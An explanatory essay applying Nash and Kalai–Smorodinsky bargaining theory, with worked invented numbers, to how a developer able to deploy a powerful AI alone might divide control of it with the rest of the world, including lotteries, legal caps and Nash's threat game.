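# Bargaining over a powerful AI when one party can deploy it alone

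## The bargain, the AI and what happens without agreement

Two parties face a bargaining problem when both would gain from any of several agreements but they prefer different ones. Examples are a buyer and a seller haggling over a house, a union and an employer, and two governments drafting a trade treaty. The modern theory starts from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), and economists and political scientists have since applied it to wages, tariffs and wars. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* uses "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including diplomacy between national AI projects.

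Suppose one party (the developer) has built an AI so capable that whoever deploys it controls nearly everything that happens afterwards, and that the developer can deploy it without asking anyone. The developer may still prefer an agreement with the rest of the world (the others), meaning a joint, binding decision on how to deploy the AI and whose aims it serves. How much of the gain from agreeing does the developer keep? Critch (2017) considers a similar question in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, where two nations, allies or adversaries, must decide whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI together. If they cannot agree on its policy, they may race to build separate systems. The developer here has already built its AI and can deploy it alone if talks fail.

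On 29 September 2026, six leading AI companies signed a one-page accord with the US president on safety controls and audits, amid mounting calls for regulation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing, and Baker Botts says in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), so how much say anyone else gets over frontier systems is still unsettled.

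### The parts of a bargaining problem

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, models talks between the European Union and a country that wants to join as a bargaining problem. The two sides negotiate the tariff that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union, and any rate from zero to 100 per cent is a possible agreement. If talks fail, the candidate keeps its old tariff and stays outside. The theorist then assigns each outcome a pair of numbers (the payoffs) showing how good it is for each side, and plots the pairs on a graph with one party's payoff on each axis.

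The pairs of payoffs that the parties can reach together fill a region of the graph. Its outer edge, the frontier, consists of the outcomes at which neither party can gain unless the other loses. The disagreement point, which lies inside the region, is the pair they get if they do not agree. The surplus is what agreement adds to the sum of the two disagreement payoffs. A bargaining rule is a formula that picks one point from any such region.

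The tariffs themselves play no further part in the analysis. Two negotiations with the same region and the same disagreement point get the same answer, however different they are otherwise. Kıbrıs notes this as a standing criticism of the whole approach, and it matters when one party holds a powerful AI. The others may end up badly off because the developer neglected them or because it set out to hurt them. If the payoffs are equal, the rule treats both cases the same.

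### The developer, the others and 100 to divide

The numbers below are invented. We use them only to apply several theories to the same case and compare the answers.

| Situation | Developer | The others | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI existed | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| The developer goes alone | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Agreed deployment | open | open | 100 |

Payoffs are transferable, so either party can pass payoff to the other at a one-to-one rate. An agreement can therefore divide the 100 in any way, and the frontier is the straight line on which the two payoffs sum to 100. The disagreement point is the go-alone outcome, with payoffs of 88 and 2. The surplus is 100 − 90 = 10.

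Neither party will accept less than it gets without a deal, so every agreement worth discussing gives the developer between 88 and 98 and the others between 2 and 12. On the graph, these agreements form the longest side of a small right-angled triangle, with the disagreement point at the right angle. Nash drew the same triangle for two bargainers who can pay each other in money.

The prize is 100, but the parties are bargaining over only 10 of it, the surplus, so the developer's share could mean its share of either amount. If they agreed on 90 for the developer and 10 for the others, the developer would get nine tenths of the prize but only a fifth of the surplus. The others would get 8 of the 10 points of surplus, which would leave them exactly where they were before the AI existed.

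Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls the disagreement point the "status quo". The name fits the tariff talks, where failure leaves the old tariff in place, but it would mislead here. The status quo in the ordinary sense is 1 and 10, and nobody returns to it when the talks collapse, because the AI exists and the developer deploys it. Nash's article excludes this kind of case by treating a simple version in which nothing one party does without the other's consent can affect the other's well-being. Here, the developer takes the others from 10 to 2 without their consent by going alone. Nash's formula still works for any region and any disagreement point, so one can use 88 and 2, but it then matters where those numbers come from and whether a party might choose them with the bargain in mind.

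### Where the lost 10 could come from

One possible cause of the loss is an accident. A developer deploying alone may have fewer people and less time to check its work. Critch argues that competing nations would be short of time if they did not cooperate. A one-in-ten chance that solo deployment leaves everybody with nothing would account for the whole loss, since 100 in nine cases and zero in the tenth average 90.

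Deploying the AI alone can also provoke resistance. Governments that object can impose sanctions, sabotage data centres or threaten force, and both sides lose from the fight. They may also withhold things the AI needs to run at full scale, above all chips and electricity. People who had no part in the decision may obey badly or only under expensive supervision, and a developer that cares about ruling with consent loses something even if they obey well. These sources of loss differ in who controls them, since the other parties decide whether to withhold chips but nobody decides the accident risk.

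If going alone lost nothing, its payoffs might be 98 and 2. They would sum to 100, the disagreement point would sit on the frontier, and no agreement could make one party better off except at the other's expense. There would be nothing to bargain over. The others would be exactly as badly off as before, with 2, but they would have nothing to offer that the developer could not take by itself. (Nash restricts his theory to cases in which both sides could gain, and Kıbrıs writes the same condition into the definition.)

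This argument is well known in the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that because fighting is risky and costly, a settlement that both states prefer to war exists under very broad conditions. States still fight, so a better deal can exist without anyone reaching it. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives three reasons why such talks can break down: the thing in dispute can't be divided, the parties are uncertain about the costs of fighting, or power is shifting between them. The example assumes these problems away, since both parties know the numbers, an agreement binds, and the 100 can be divided. The last assumption looks the oddest when the dispute is over what an AI is for.

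### Why payoffs are utilities

The 88 is a utility, a number on a scale that ranks gambles as well as certain outcomes. It is not a sum of money or 88 per cent of the world's resources. The scale puts the worst outcome for the developer at 0 and the best, an AI that serves the developer alone, at 100. An outcome has payoff 88 if the developer is indifferent between getting it for sure and taking a gamble with an 88 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 12 per cent chance of the worst.

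Nash took this scale from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. It exists if a party's preferences satisfy a few conditions: the party can rank any two prospects, the ranking is consistent, small changes in probability never cause jumps in preference, and replacing one prospect inside a gamble with an equally good one leaves the gamble equally good. A gamble is then worth the probability-weighted average of its parts, so a coin toss between outcomes worth 100 and 0 is worth 50.

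Bargaining over an AI needs such a scale because deployment is a gamble, and a payoff of 88 may already be an average over success and disaster. The parties may also want to settle their dispute by lot. The scale does not allow comparisons between people. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, so doubling all of a party's payoffs changes nothing about its preferences. "Surplus", which adds the two parties' payoffs, makes sense only because the example assumes that payoffs are transferable. Nash defends this assumption for money when the amounts are small enough that each extra dollar is worth about as much as the last. It is harder to defend when the stakes are nearly everything, since a party that already controls half the world's future may care much less about the other half.

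### Dividing control over an AI's aims

The most direct way to divide control is by shares, with the AI or the resources it commands working for one party part of the time, or in part of the world, and for the other party the rest. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* raises such resource-sharing treaties, along with safeguards and ways to void the treaties.

Some aims cannot be divided that way. Two parties who want incompatible laws for the same territory cannot each have half, but they can draw lots. Nash assumes that if two outcomes are available, so is every gamble between them. Critch applies this idea to AI. The AI stores a random number before it receives any input, uses it once to pick which of two policies to follow, and never switches. In the example, an AI that serves only the developer with probability 90 per cent and only the others with probability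 10 per cent yields expected payoffs of 90 and 10, the same as a 90–10 division. A party that loses the draw loses everything, so the agreement has to hold even then.

When extra control is worth less and less, a share of control is worth more to a party than an equivalent chance of getting all of it. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use the example of Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake for them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30, so splitting it gives each of them 20, while tossing a coin for it gives each an expected 15.

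The remaining option is to have the AI maximise a weighted sum of both parties' utilities, w times one party's plus (1 − w) times the other's. The idea comes from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If the parties can mix policies by lot and hold the same beliefs, every policy on the frontier maximises some such sum. However, w is not a share of control. With the cake, any weight on Alice between one third and two thirds produces an even split, and any weight above two thirds gives her all of it. With transferable payoffs, a weight of 0.51 on the developer gives it the entire 100, and at exactly 0.5 the AI is indifferent between all possible divisions. No weight would make the AI prefer one particular division in which both parties get something, so the parties in the example would have to write the division itself into the agreement.

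Fixed weights also fail when the parties disagree about facts. Say Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will turn out red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If a robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed right, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from an even split. Critch and Russell prove that no robot with fixed weights can implement this bet when it acts on what it sees. The weights have to change in proportion to how well each party's beliefs predicted the observation. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Alice's weight is then above two thirds, so she gets the whole cake.

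So a difference in beliefs can also create surplus, even when going alone destroys nothing, provided that both sides have something to stake. The example excludes this source of surplus by giving the parties the same beliefs. Critch and Russell's result assumes that the parties still disagree after learning each other's beliefs.

These devices are useful only if the AI reliably does what the agreement specifies and the developer cannot secretly change it afterwards. Critch points out that aligning an AI with even one person is hard.

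### Predicting a division and recommending one

A bargaining rule takes the region and the disagreement point and returns a division. Kıbrıs distinguishes two ways to read that division. It may be a prediction of where the parties will end up, judged by how well it describes real negotiations, or a recommendation of what an arbitrator ought to award, judged by how useful it is to the negotiators in reaching a desirable agreement. Both readings use the same formulas, and theorists derive them from many of the same conditions. One such condition is that the parties end up on the frontier. For a prediction, the reasoning is that rational people will not pass up a gain available to both, and for a recommendation, it is that an arbitrator should not make them do so.

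Nash wanted to know how much satisfaction each person "should expect to get from the situation", which reads most naturally as a prediction. He idealised the bargainers as highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed of each other's tastes. Dasgupta and Maskin (2007) write in *Bargaining and Destructive Power* that Luce and Raiffa later, in 1957, interpreted Nash's conditions as norms for an arbitration scheme, which Nash had not done.

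When a developer can deploy alone, it matters a great deal whether a bargaining rule is meant as a prediction or a recommendation. Any rule that leaves neither party worse off than at the disagreement point gives the developer at least 88. As a prediction this is unsurprising, since a party that can get 88 by walking out will not sign for 80. As a recommendation it means that the arbitrator treats the developer's power to leave everyone else with 2 as entitling it to at least 88. Someone can accept the prediction and still think the recommendation indefensible.

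## Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's solutions with a fixed disagreement point

Nash's 1950 article sets out conditions that a sensible division should meet and proves that only one formula meets them all. Economists call such conditions axioms. The article takes the disagreement point as fixed. In the example, that means the developer gets 88 and the others get 2 if the talks fail, whatever either side has said beforehand. (Three years later, Nash let the parties choose their threats.)

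### Four axioms and one formula

The axioms are:

- Efficiency: the parties end up on the frontier.
- Symmetry: if the parties have equal disagreement payoffs, and the region stays the same when they swap places, they get equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: moving the zero of a party's utility scale, or changing its unit, has no effect on what the parties actually agree to.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would settle on some outcome, and outcomes they would not have chosen become unavailable, they still settle on it.

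Nash took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill. Scale invariance follows from the fact that the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary. He defended the last axiom by arguing that if two rational people would agree on some outcome from a large set, they should be willing to promise each other not to consider anything outside a smaller set that contains it. They lose nothing by the promise, and it puts them in the same position as two people who had only the smaller set to begin with. Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, lists a fifth axiom, individual rationality, under which neither party gets less than its disagreement payoff.

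The only rule that satisfies these axioms picks the outcome with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. If the developer gets x and the others get y, the parties maximise

(x − 88) × (y − 2).

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each object has a utility for each of them. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives up everything except the box and Jack gives up everything except the hat. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Jack also gave up the hat, the gains would be 14 and 3, for a product of 42. Bill's larger gain doesn't mean he got the better deal, because their utility scales can't be compared. If we double all of Jack's utilities, the gains become 12 and 10, and the same trade still has the largest product.

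### Why no other formula works

The proof begins by changing the units of utility, which scale invariance permits, so that the disagreement point is at (0, 0) and the point with the largest product of gains is at (1, 1).

No available point can now have payoffs that sum to more than 2. Suppose (3, 0) were available. The parties could then agree on a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of (3, 0) and a 90 per cent chance of (1, 1). Their expected payoffs would be 1.2 and 0.9, with a product of 1.08, which contradicts the assumption that no available point has a higher product than (1, 1). The same argument rules out any other point whose payoffs sum to more than 2, as long as the lottery gives that point a small enough chance.

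So the whole region lies on or below the line on which the payoffs sum to 2. We can therefore enclose it in a square that has one side on that line and is symmetric about the line of equal payoffs. If the parties could reach every point in the square, symmetry would require equal payoffs and efficiency would require payoffs that sum to 2, so the solution would be (1, 1). The actual region lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives its solution is also (1, 1).

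Nash's proof uses the contested axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, only in its last step, to get from a square containing the feasible region back to the region itself. If a bargaining problem is symmetric from the start, the other three axioms determine its solution.

### Splitting the surplus equally

The example is symmetric once the disagreement payoffs are subtracted, because each party can gain anything from 0 to 10 as long as the two gains sum to no more than 10. Symmetry and efficiency therefore require each to gain 5, so the developer gets 93 and the others get 7. The product of the gains is 5 × 5 = 25, while an uneven split such as 6 and 4 gives 24.

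Nash reached the same result, equal profits, for bargainers who can pay each other. If Bill and Jack's utilities were dollar values, they could gain at most 18 dollars together, by swapping Bill's book for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill would then pay Jack 9 dollars, so that each gains 9.

We can write the developer's payoff as

50 + (88 − 2) ÷ 2 = 93,

so the deal depends only on the difference between the two disagreement payoffs. If the developer could get 89 alone, the surplus would fall to 9 and the developer would get 89 + 4.5 = 93.5. If it still got 88 alone but the others got 1, the surplus would rise to 11 and the developer would get 88 + 5.5, which is also 93.5. Each extra unit for the developer, or each unit less for the others, moves the deal by half a unit. A developer could therefore gain as much from making the others' fallback worse as from improving its own.

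The same formula shows how much the developer gains in the deal from making solo deployment safer. Suppose again that a one-in-ten accident risk accounts for the whole loss from going alone. Without an accident, the developer gets 97.8 and the others 2.2, or 88 and 2 on average. If the risk were 20 per cent, the averages would be 78.2 and 1.8, and the deal would give the developer 88.2 and the others 11.8. Each extra percentage point of accident risk lowers the developer's share of the deal by slightly less than half a point, even though the accident never happens if the parties agree.

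### Unequal bargaining power

*Stability, Fairness and random walks* (2017) calls efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance "exceedingly natural" and reports that they have gone essentially unchallenged. That seems too strong for symmetry, because two parties can face a symmetric problem and still differ in how well they bargain.

Without symmetry, a whole family of rules satisfies the axioms, as Kıbrıs explains. Each party has a weight for its bargaining power, and the two weights sum to 1. If the developer's weight is p, the parties maximise

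(x − 88)^p × (y − 2)^(1 − p).

At the maximum, a tiny transfer from one party to the other leaves this product unchanged. That happens when the gains are in the ratio p to 1 − p, so the developer gets 88 + 10p.

| Developer's weight | Developer | The others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 4 |
| 1 | 98 | 2 |

If the developer's weight is 0.2, the others get back the 10 they had before the AI existed. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, derive each of these weighted rules both from axioms and from a game in which the parties make demands in sequence.

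The 88 already takes the AI into account, so giving the developer a weight of 0.88 because it has the AI would count the AI twice and raise the developer's payoff to 96.8. Only something the disagreement point leaves out can justify a higher weight, such as greater patience or better negotiating (which the AI might help with).

Weights also change how much each side's fallback matters. With a weight of 0.8, the developer gains only 0.2 from each extra unit of its own go-alone payoff, but 0.8 from each unit by which the others' fallback payoff falls. This is because it takes 80% of the surplus, which shrinks when its own fallback improves and grows when the others' fallback worsens.

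### The 88-to-98 limit

The developer gets between 88 and 98 of the 100 under any choice of weight and under any other rule that both parties would accept. It will not take less than 88, and the others will not take less than 2, which leaves at most 98 for the developer.

The range of payoffs the developer could get from a deal doesn't depend on symmetry, scale invariance, independence of irrelevant alternatives or efficiency. Its width always equals the surplus. If going alone would give the developer only 30 and the others 2, the range would run from 30 to 98, and the choice of bargaining rule could change the developer's payoff by up to 68 points. A stronger go-alone outcome leaves a smaller surplus, so the choice of rule matters less.

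The developer gets nearly everything under any rule. For the others, who had 10 before the AI existed, the rule determines whether they end up slightly better off than before or lose most of what they had.

Some rules break the limit. Kıbrıs describes one, the utilitarian rule, which ignores the disagreement point and picks whatever maximises the sum of the payoffs. In the example, every division of the 100 has the same sum, so an arbitrator using this rule could recommend an even split, but the developer would refuse it.

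### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, also prove that only one rule satisfies their four axioms. They keep efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but drop independence of irrelevant alternatives. Howard Raiffa had proposed the same rule in 1953.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule starts from the highest payoff each party could get without pushing the other below its disagreement payoff. Kıbrıs calls this the aspiration payoff. In the example it is 98 for the developer and 12 for the others. The rule gives each party the same fraction of its best possible gain over its disagreement payoff, and makes that fraction as large as possible. On the graph, a straight line from the disagreement point (88, 2) to the point (98, 12) meets the frontier at the solution, (93, 7). Each party's best possible gain is 10, and each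 gets half of it.

The replacement axiom, individual monotonicity, requires that a party not end up with less when new agreements become possible and the other party's aspiration payoff stays the same.

Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose the parties can't transfer payoffs and have three possible deals, which they can also mix by lottery.

| Deal | Developer | The others |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 6 |
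| B | 91 | 5 |
| C | 92 | 2 |

Nash's rule picks deal B because its gains of 3 and 3 have the largest available product, 9. Suppose a fourth deal, D, becomes available and gives the developer 92 and the others 4.8. For every payoff above 88 that the developer might get, the others can now get more than before, and the aspiration payoffs are still 92 and 6. But D has gains of 4 and 2.8, with a product of 11.2, so Nash's rule switches to D and the others' payoff falls from 5 to 4.8. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also picks B at first, but once D is available it picks a mixture of A and D worth about 91.1 to the developer and 5.1 to the others, so both do better than at B.

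Kalai and Smorodinsky's proof starts from a small region inside the actual bargaining region, whereas Nash's starts from a larger region that contains it. With the disagreement point scaled to (0, 0) and both aspiration payoffs to 1, the diagonal meets the frontier at a point (k, k). The small region with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (k, k) is symmetric, so each party gets k there. The actual region contains the small one and has the same aspiration payoffs, so by monotonicity neither party gets less than k. Since (k, k) lies on the frontier, neither can get more.

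Nash's proof starts with a region larger than the one being bargained over and cuts it down, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's starts with a smaller region and adds to it. The original 100-point example is already symmetric, so neither step is needed and both rules must give 93 and 7.

### When the others are risk-averse

The rules give different answers when the problem is not symmetric. Suppose now that 88, 2 and 100 are shares of control instead of utilities. The developer's utility still equals its share, but the others' utility is the square root of theirs. The others are therefore risk-averse, and value a guaranteed share of 4 as highly as an even chance of 16 or nothing.

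If the others get a share s, the developer gains 12 − s compared with going alone, and the others gain √s − √2. Nash's rule maximises the product of these gains. Setting the product's derivative to zero gives 3s − 2√2 × √s − 12 = 0, so s is about 6.4 and the developer gets about 93.6.

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the two fractions have to match:

(12 − s) ÷ 10 = (√s − √2) ÷ (√12 − √2).

Here s is about 6.5, and the developer gets 93.5. Risk aversion lowers the others' share by about half a point under either rule, and the two rules' results differ by only a tenth of a point.

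Kıbrıs makes the same change to the tariff talks and gets a much bigger effect. When both sides' utilities are linear, both rules give a tariff of 50 per cent. If the candidate country's utility is instead the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to 33 per cent under Nash's rule and 38 per cent under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The effect is bigger because the tariff can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent and disagreement is worth zero to both sides. With a powerful AI, the parties divide only 10 points out of 100, and the others start from 2, where the square root rises less steeply than it does near zero.

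Risk aversion hurts a side because it makes that side less willing to risk a collapse in the talks to get a little more. At 93 and 7, the developer is 5 above its go-alone payoff, so for another 0.01 it would accept a chance of collapse of up to 0.2 per cent (0.01 divided by 5). The others would accept only about 0.15 per cent for the same 0.01, because the extra share is worth less to them compared with what they stand to lose. If the side less willing to risk a collapse gives way, the deal shifts in the developer's favour until both sides would accept the same risk, about 0.18 per cent, which happens exactly at Nash's solution.

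Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that a party does better against a more risk-averse opponent under both rules. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that this result is fragile. It holds if one bargainer is more averse than another to every gamble. But for any bargainer, they construct a second one who is more averse to all gambles except those that risk breakdown, or something about as bad, and who is still tougher against every opponent. Under Nash's rule, then, we can't infer how tough a party is from its attitude to gambles among good outcomes. The others' toughness depends on how much they fear being left with 2.

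The developer's own risk aversion may matter more. Suppose its utility is now the square root of its share and the others are risk-neutral. If going alone gives it 88 for certain, it still gets about 93 under Nash's rule, because the square root is almost a straight line between 88 and 98. If going alone instead gives it a 90 per cent chance of 97.8 and a 10 per cent chance of nothing, the average is still 88, but the developer would prefer any certain share above 79.2. Its share of the deal then falls to about 88.5. The risk of getting nothing lowers its share by about 4.5 points, far more than either party loses through the choice between the two rules.

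Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found that risk aversion can instead be an advantage if the agreement is itself a gamble. If an agreement might leave a party worse off than no agreement, a more risk-averse party needs better terms before it will sign.

This case is realistic for an AI whose aims can't be split, so that the parties have to draw lots over whom it serves. Assume again that if the developer goes alone, it gets 88 for sure and the others get 2. If both parties are risk-neutral, Nash's rule gives the developer a 93 per cent chance of winning the draw. If the developer's utility is the square root of its share, it needs at least a 93.8 per cent chance to enter the draw, and Nash's rule gives it 95.9 per cent. If instead the others have the square-root utility and the developer is risk-neutral, the others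 need at least a 14.1 per cent chance and the developer needs 88 per cent. These add up to more than 100 per cent, so no lottery suits both parties, although they could both gain from a division if one were possible.

Nash assumed that each side knows the other's preferences. Without that assumption, the others would do well to hide their risk aversion. Kıbrıs analyzes a game where both sides in the tariff talks report their own utilities, and each does best by claiming to be risk-neutral. In the AI example, this would raise the others from 6.4 back to 7. But this advice depends on the model. In Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, each side waits for the other to give in without knowing exactly what opponent it faces. A party can then lose when its opponent becomes more risk-averse, and may want to appear more risk-averse than it is.

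### When a law caps the developer's payoff

If a law barred agreements that give the developer more than 95 in the original example, where payoffs are transferable, Nash's rule would still give 93 and 7. The law removes only outcomes that the parties would not have chosen, and under independence of irrelevant alternatives, removing them does not change the solution.

The developer's best possible gain shrinks from 10 to 7, while the others' stays at 10. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the parties therefore split the surplus of 10 in the ratio 7 to 10, which gives the developer 88 + 4.1 = 92.1 and the others 7.9.

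| Cap on the developer | Nash: developer and others | Kalai–Smorodinsky: developer and others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 and 7 | 93 and 7 |
| 95 | 93 and 7 | 92.1 and 7.9 |
| 92 | 92 and 8 | 90.9 and 9.1 |
| 90 | 90 and 10 | 89.7 and 10.3 |

Under Nash's rule, a cap on the developer's payoff has no effect unless it is below 93, in which case the developer gets exactly the cap. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, every cap below 98 helps the others a little. To leave the others with the 10 they had before the AI, a legislature would need a cap of 90 under Nash's rule and 90.5 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

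A cap of 85 would backfire if it applied only to agreements, because no lawful agreement would then give the developer as much as going alone. The developer would go alone, and the others would get 2.

Lowering the developer's go-alone payoff helps the others more than a cap does. If a law cut that payoff from 88 to 80 while the others still got 2 without a deal, both rules would give the developer 89 and the others 11. The others would gain 4 points, compared with nothing under Nash's rule and 0.9 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's from a cap of 95. But such a law would be hard to enforce, because it would have to work against a developer that had just deployed an AI able to control nearly everything.

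### The two contested axioms

Nash's axioms and Kalai and Smorodinsky's axioms each allow only one rule, and the two rules differ. So no rule can satisfy the three axioms they share along with both independence of irrelevant alternatives and individual monotonicity.

Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, notes that Nash himself expressed misgivings about independence in 1953. Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that the removed outcomes may all have favoured the same party, in which case the choice should shift towards the other party. Their objection applies to the cap at 95, which removes only outcomes that favoured the developer. Thomson prefers the name "contraction independence" because calling the removed outcomes "irrelevant" takes a side in the argument.

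The forum post *No independence of irrelevant alternatives* objects that options nobody picks can still serve as bargaining chips. An option that someone would never pick is irrelevant when they choose alone. But when two people with opposite rankings bargain over five options, each can use the options at their preferred end to argue for a compromise in the middle. If the two options at one end disappear, the compromise moves towards the other end.

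The argument about risking a collapse supports Nash's axiom. If each party weighs a slightly better deal against the chance of losing the one on the table, only outcomes close to that deal matter. A developer that is offered 93 and is deciding whether to hold out for 93.1 has no reason to care whether the law would allow it 97. The objection to the axiom is strongest if people bargain by opening with their best case and meeting in the middle, because a cap then changes the developer's opening claim. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule fits that kind of bargaining. Real negotiators probably do some of each.

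Another argument for independence applies to arbitrators. Narahari points out that an arbitrator who scores every outcome by some measure of social gain and picks the highest will always satisfy independence. Removing lower-scoring outcomes can't change which one scores highest. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the scores depend on the aspiration payoffs, so they can change when outcomes are removed.

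Individual monotonicity protects a party only if the other side's aspiration payoff stays the same. When a legislature lifts the cap of 95, new agreements become possible and none disappears, yet under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule the others drop from 7.9 to 7. Kıbrıs describes the egalitarian rule, under which no party ever loses when the set of agreements grows. It gives both parties equal gains, but it is not scale invariant because it compares their utilities directly.

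*The Bargaining Problem Revisited* draws on experiments to argue that people sometimes insist on a minimum when they bargain, and so reach agreements that neither rule predicts. It treats this as a reasonable way to bargain and prefers it to monotonicity. If the others insisted on at least the 10 they had before the AI, the remaining agreements would give the developer between 88 and 90, and the developer could still accept any of them.

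Kıbrıs also reports a game, analysed by Van Damme in 1986, in which the parties compete over which bargaining rule to use. Each party names a rule. If the two rules lead to different outcomes, neither party may receive more than its own rule would have given it, and the parties apply both rules again to the outcomes that remain. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name Nash's.

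With the cap at 95, the developer would name Nash's rule, which gives it 93, and the others would name Kalai and Smorodinsky's, which gives them 7.9. Those amounts are the most each side can get in the next round. Nash's rule still gives the developer 93 and the others 7, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's now gives the others only 7.4. A round later it gives them 7.2, and their claim keeps falling towards 7.

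That does not settle the dispute, because other games give different results. Anbarci and Boyd (2011), in *Nash Demand Game and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, study two versions of a game in which both parties state demands. In one, the equilibrium is Nash's solution. In the other, the possible outcomes depend on the chance that the talks break down, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution is the most robust equilibrium.

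## Nash's game of choosing threats

Both sides have so far taken the disagreement payoffs of 88 and 2 as given, but either may want to change them before the talks begin. The developer could announce that without a deal it will use the AI to shut the others out of everything it controls. The others could threaten to cut off its chips and electricity. Houba and Bolt, in their survey of negotiation models, count as a threat any action negotiators can take outside the negotiating room, such as calling a strike or starting a trade war.

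Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to such cases. He assumed that threats are committed, meaning that a party has to carry out its threat if the talks fail, even when it would rather not. A credible threat needs no such assumption, because its maker would want to carry it out anyway. Whether committed threats count, or only credible ones, makes a large difference to the developer and an even larger one to the others.

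### From threats to a deal

Nash's game has four steps.

1. Each party chooses a threat without knowing the other's choice. The threat may be a gamble between several actions.
2. The parties learn each other's threats. The payoffs they would get from carrying out both become the disagreement point.
3. Each party names the payoff it demands, again without knowing the other's choice.
4. If some agreement meets both demands, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise both carry out their threats.

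The last two steps, which economists now call the Nash demand game, do not determine the division by themselves. With the disagreement point at 88 and 2, the developer might demand 90 and the others 10. Neither side could then do better by changing its demand, because asking for more would trigger the threats and asking for less would lower its payoff. The same holds for 97 and 3, and for every other pair that sums to 100 and leaves neither side below its disagreement payoff.

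Nash got around this by making the parties slightly unsure how much they can have in total. A party that raises its demand then runs a small extra risk of losing its whole gain over the disagreement point. With transferable payoffs, the risk depends only on the sum of the demands, so a small increase adds the same risk whichever party makes it. The party with the smaller gain has less to lose, so it keeps raising its demand until the two gains are equal. Abreu and Pearce (2007) note in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games With Contracts* that as the uncertainty shrinks to zero, this procedure leads to the division that maximises the product of the gains.

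Both parties can therefore foresee, when they choose their threats, what deal will follow. If the threats would give the developer a and the others b, an equal split of the surplus gives the developer

(100 + a − b) ÷ 2

and the others (100 − a + b) ÷ 2. The developer wants the gap between the two disagreement payoffs, a − b, to be as large as possible and the others want it as small as possible, so choosing threats is a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses.

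John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such a game has a value, here called v. The developer has a threat that makes the gap at least v on average, whatever the others do, and the others have a threat that keeps it down to v. The developer's payoff in the deal is therefore

(100 + v) ÷ 2.

*Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) credits the mathematician Lloyd Shapley with this short form of Nash's result. Several pairs of threats may lead to the same v, but the payoffs are unique.

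### Shutting out and obstructing

In the example, the developer can threaten to deploy the AI alone, or to deploy it and also shut the others out by denying them its output and the resources it controls. The others can threaten to adapt to whatever the developer does, or to obstruct it by withholding chips and electricity and attacking its data centres. The numbers are again invented. Each cell gives the developer's payoff, then the others' payoff, then the gap between them.

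| | The others adapt | The others obstruct |
|---|---|---|
| The developer deploys | 88, 2 (gap 86) | 70, −6 (gap 76) |
| The developer shuts the others out | 84, −10 (gap 94) | 60, −14 (gap 74) |

The others would get a payoff of zero from an agreed AI that served only the developer. Their payoffs can fall below zero because an AI that somebody uses to hurt them is worse for them than one that ignores them.

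Suppose both sides can bind themselves to their threats. Obstruction brings the gap down to 76 if the developer threatens only to deploy, and to 74 if it threatens to shut the others out. The developer therefore does best to threaten deployment, which guarantees a gap of at least 76. The others do best to obstruct, which keeps the gap to at most 76, whereas adapting would let it rise to 94. So v is 76, and the developer gets (100 + 76) ÷ 2 = 88, while the others get 12.

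The surplus over the new disagreement point of 70 and −6 is 36, and each side gets 18 of it, for final payoffs of 88 and 12. Nobody carries out a threat, because the parties sign and divide the full 100. By threatening to obstruct, the others still gain the whole surplus of 10 over the go-alone outcome, and they end up with 2 points more than they had before the AI existed.

The developer gets exactly its go-alone payoff only because of the numbers chosen. If obstruction left a deploying developer with 66 instead of 70, the gap in that cell would be 72, so the developer would threaten to shut the others out. The gap would then be 74, and the developer's payoff in the deal would be 87. The earlier floor of 88 no longer holds once the others have bound themselves to obstruct, because the developer would then get less than that by walking out.

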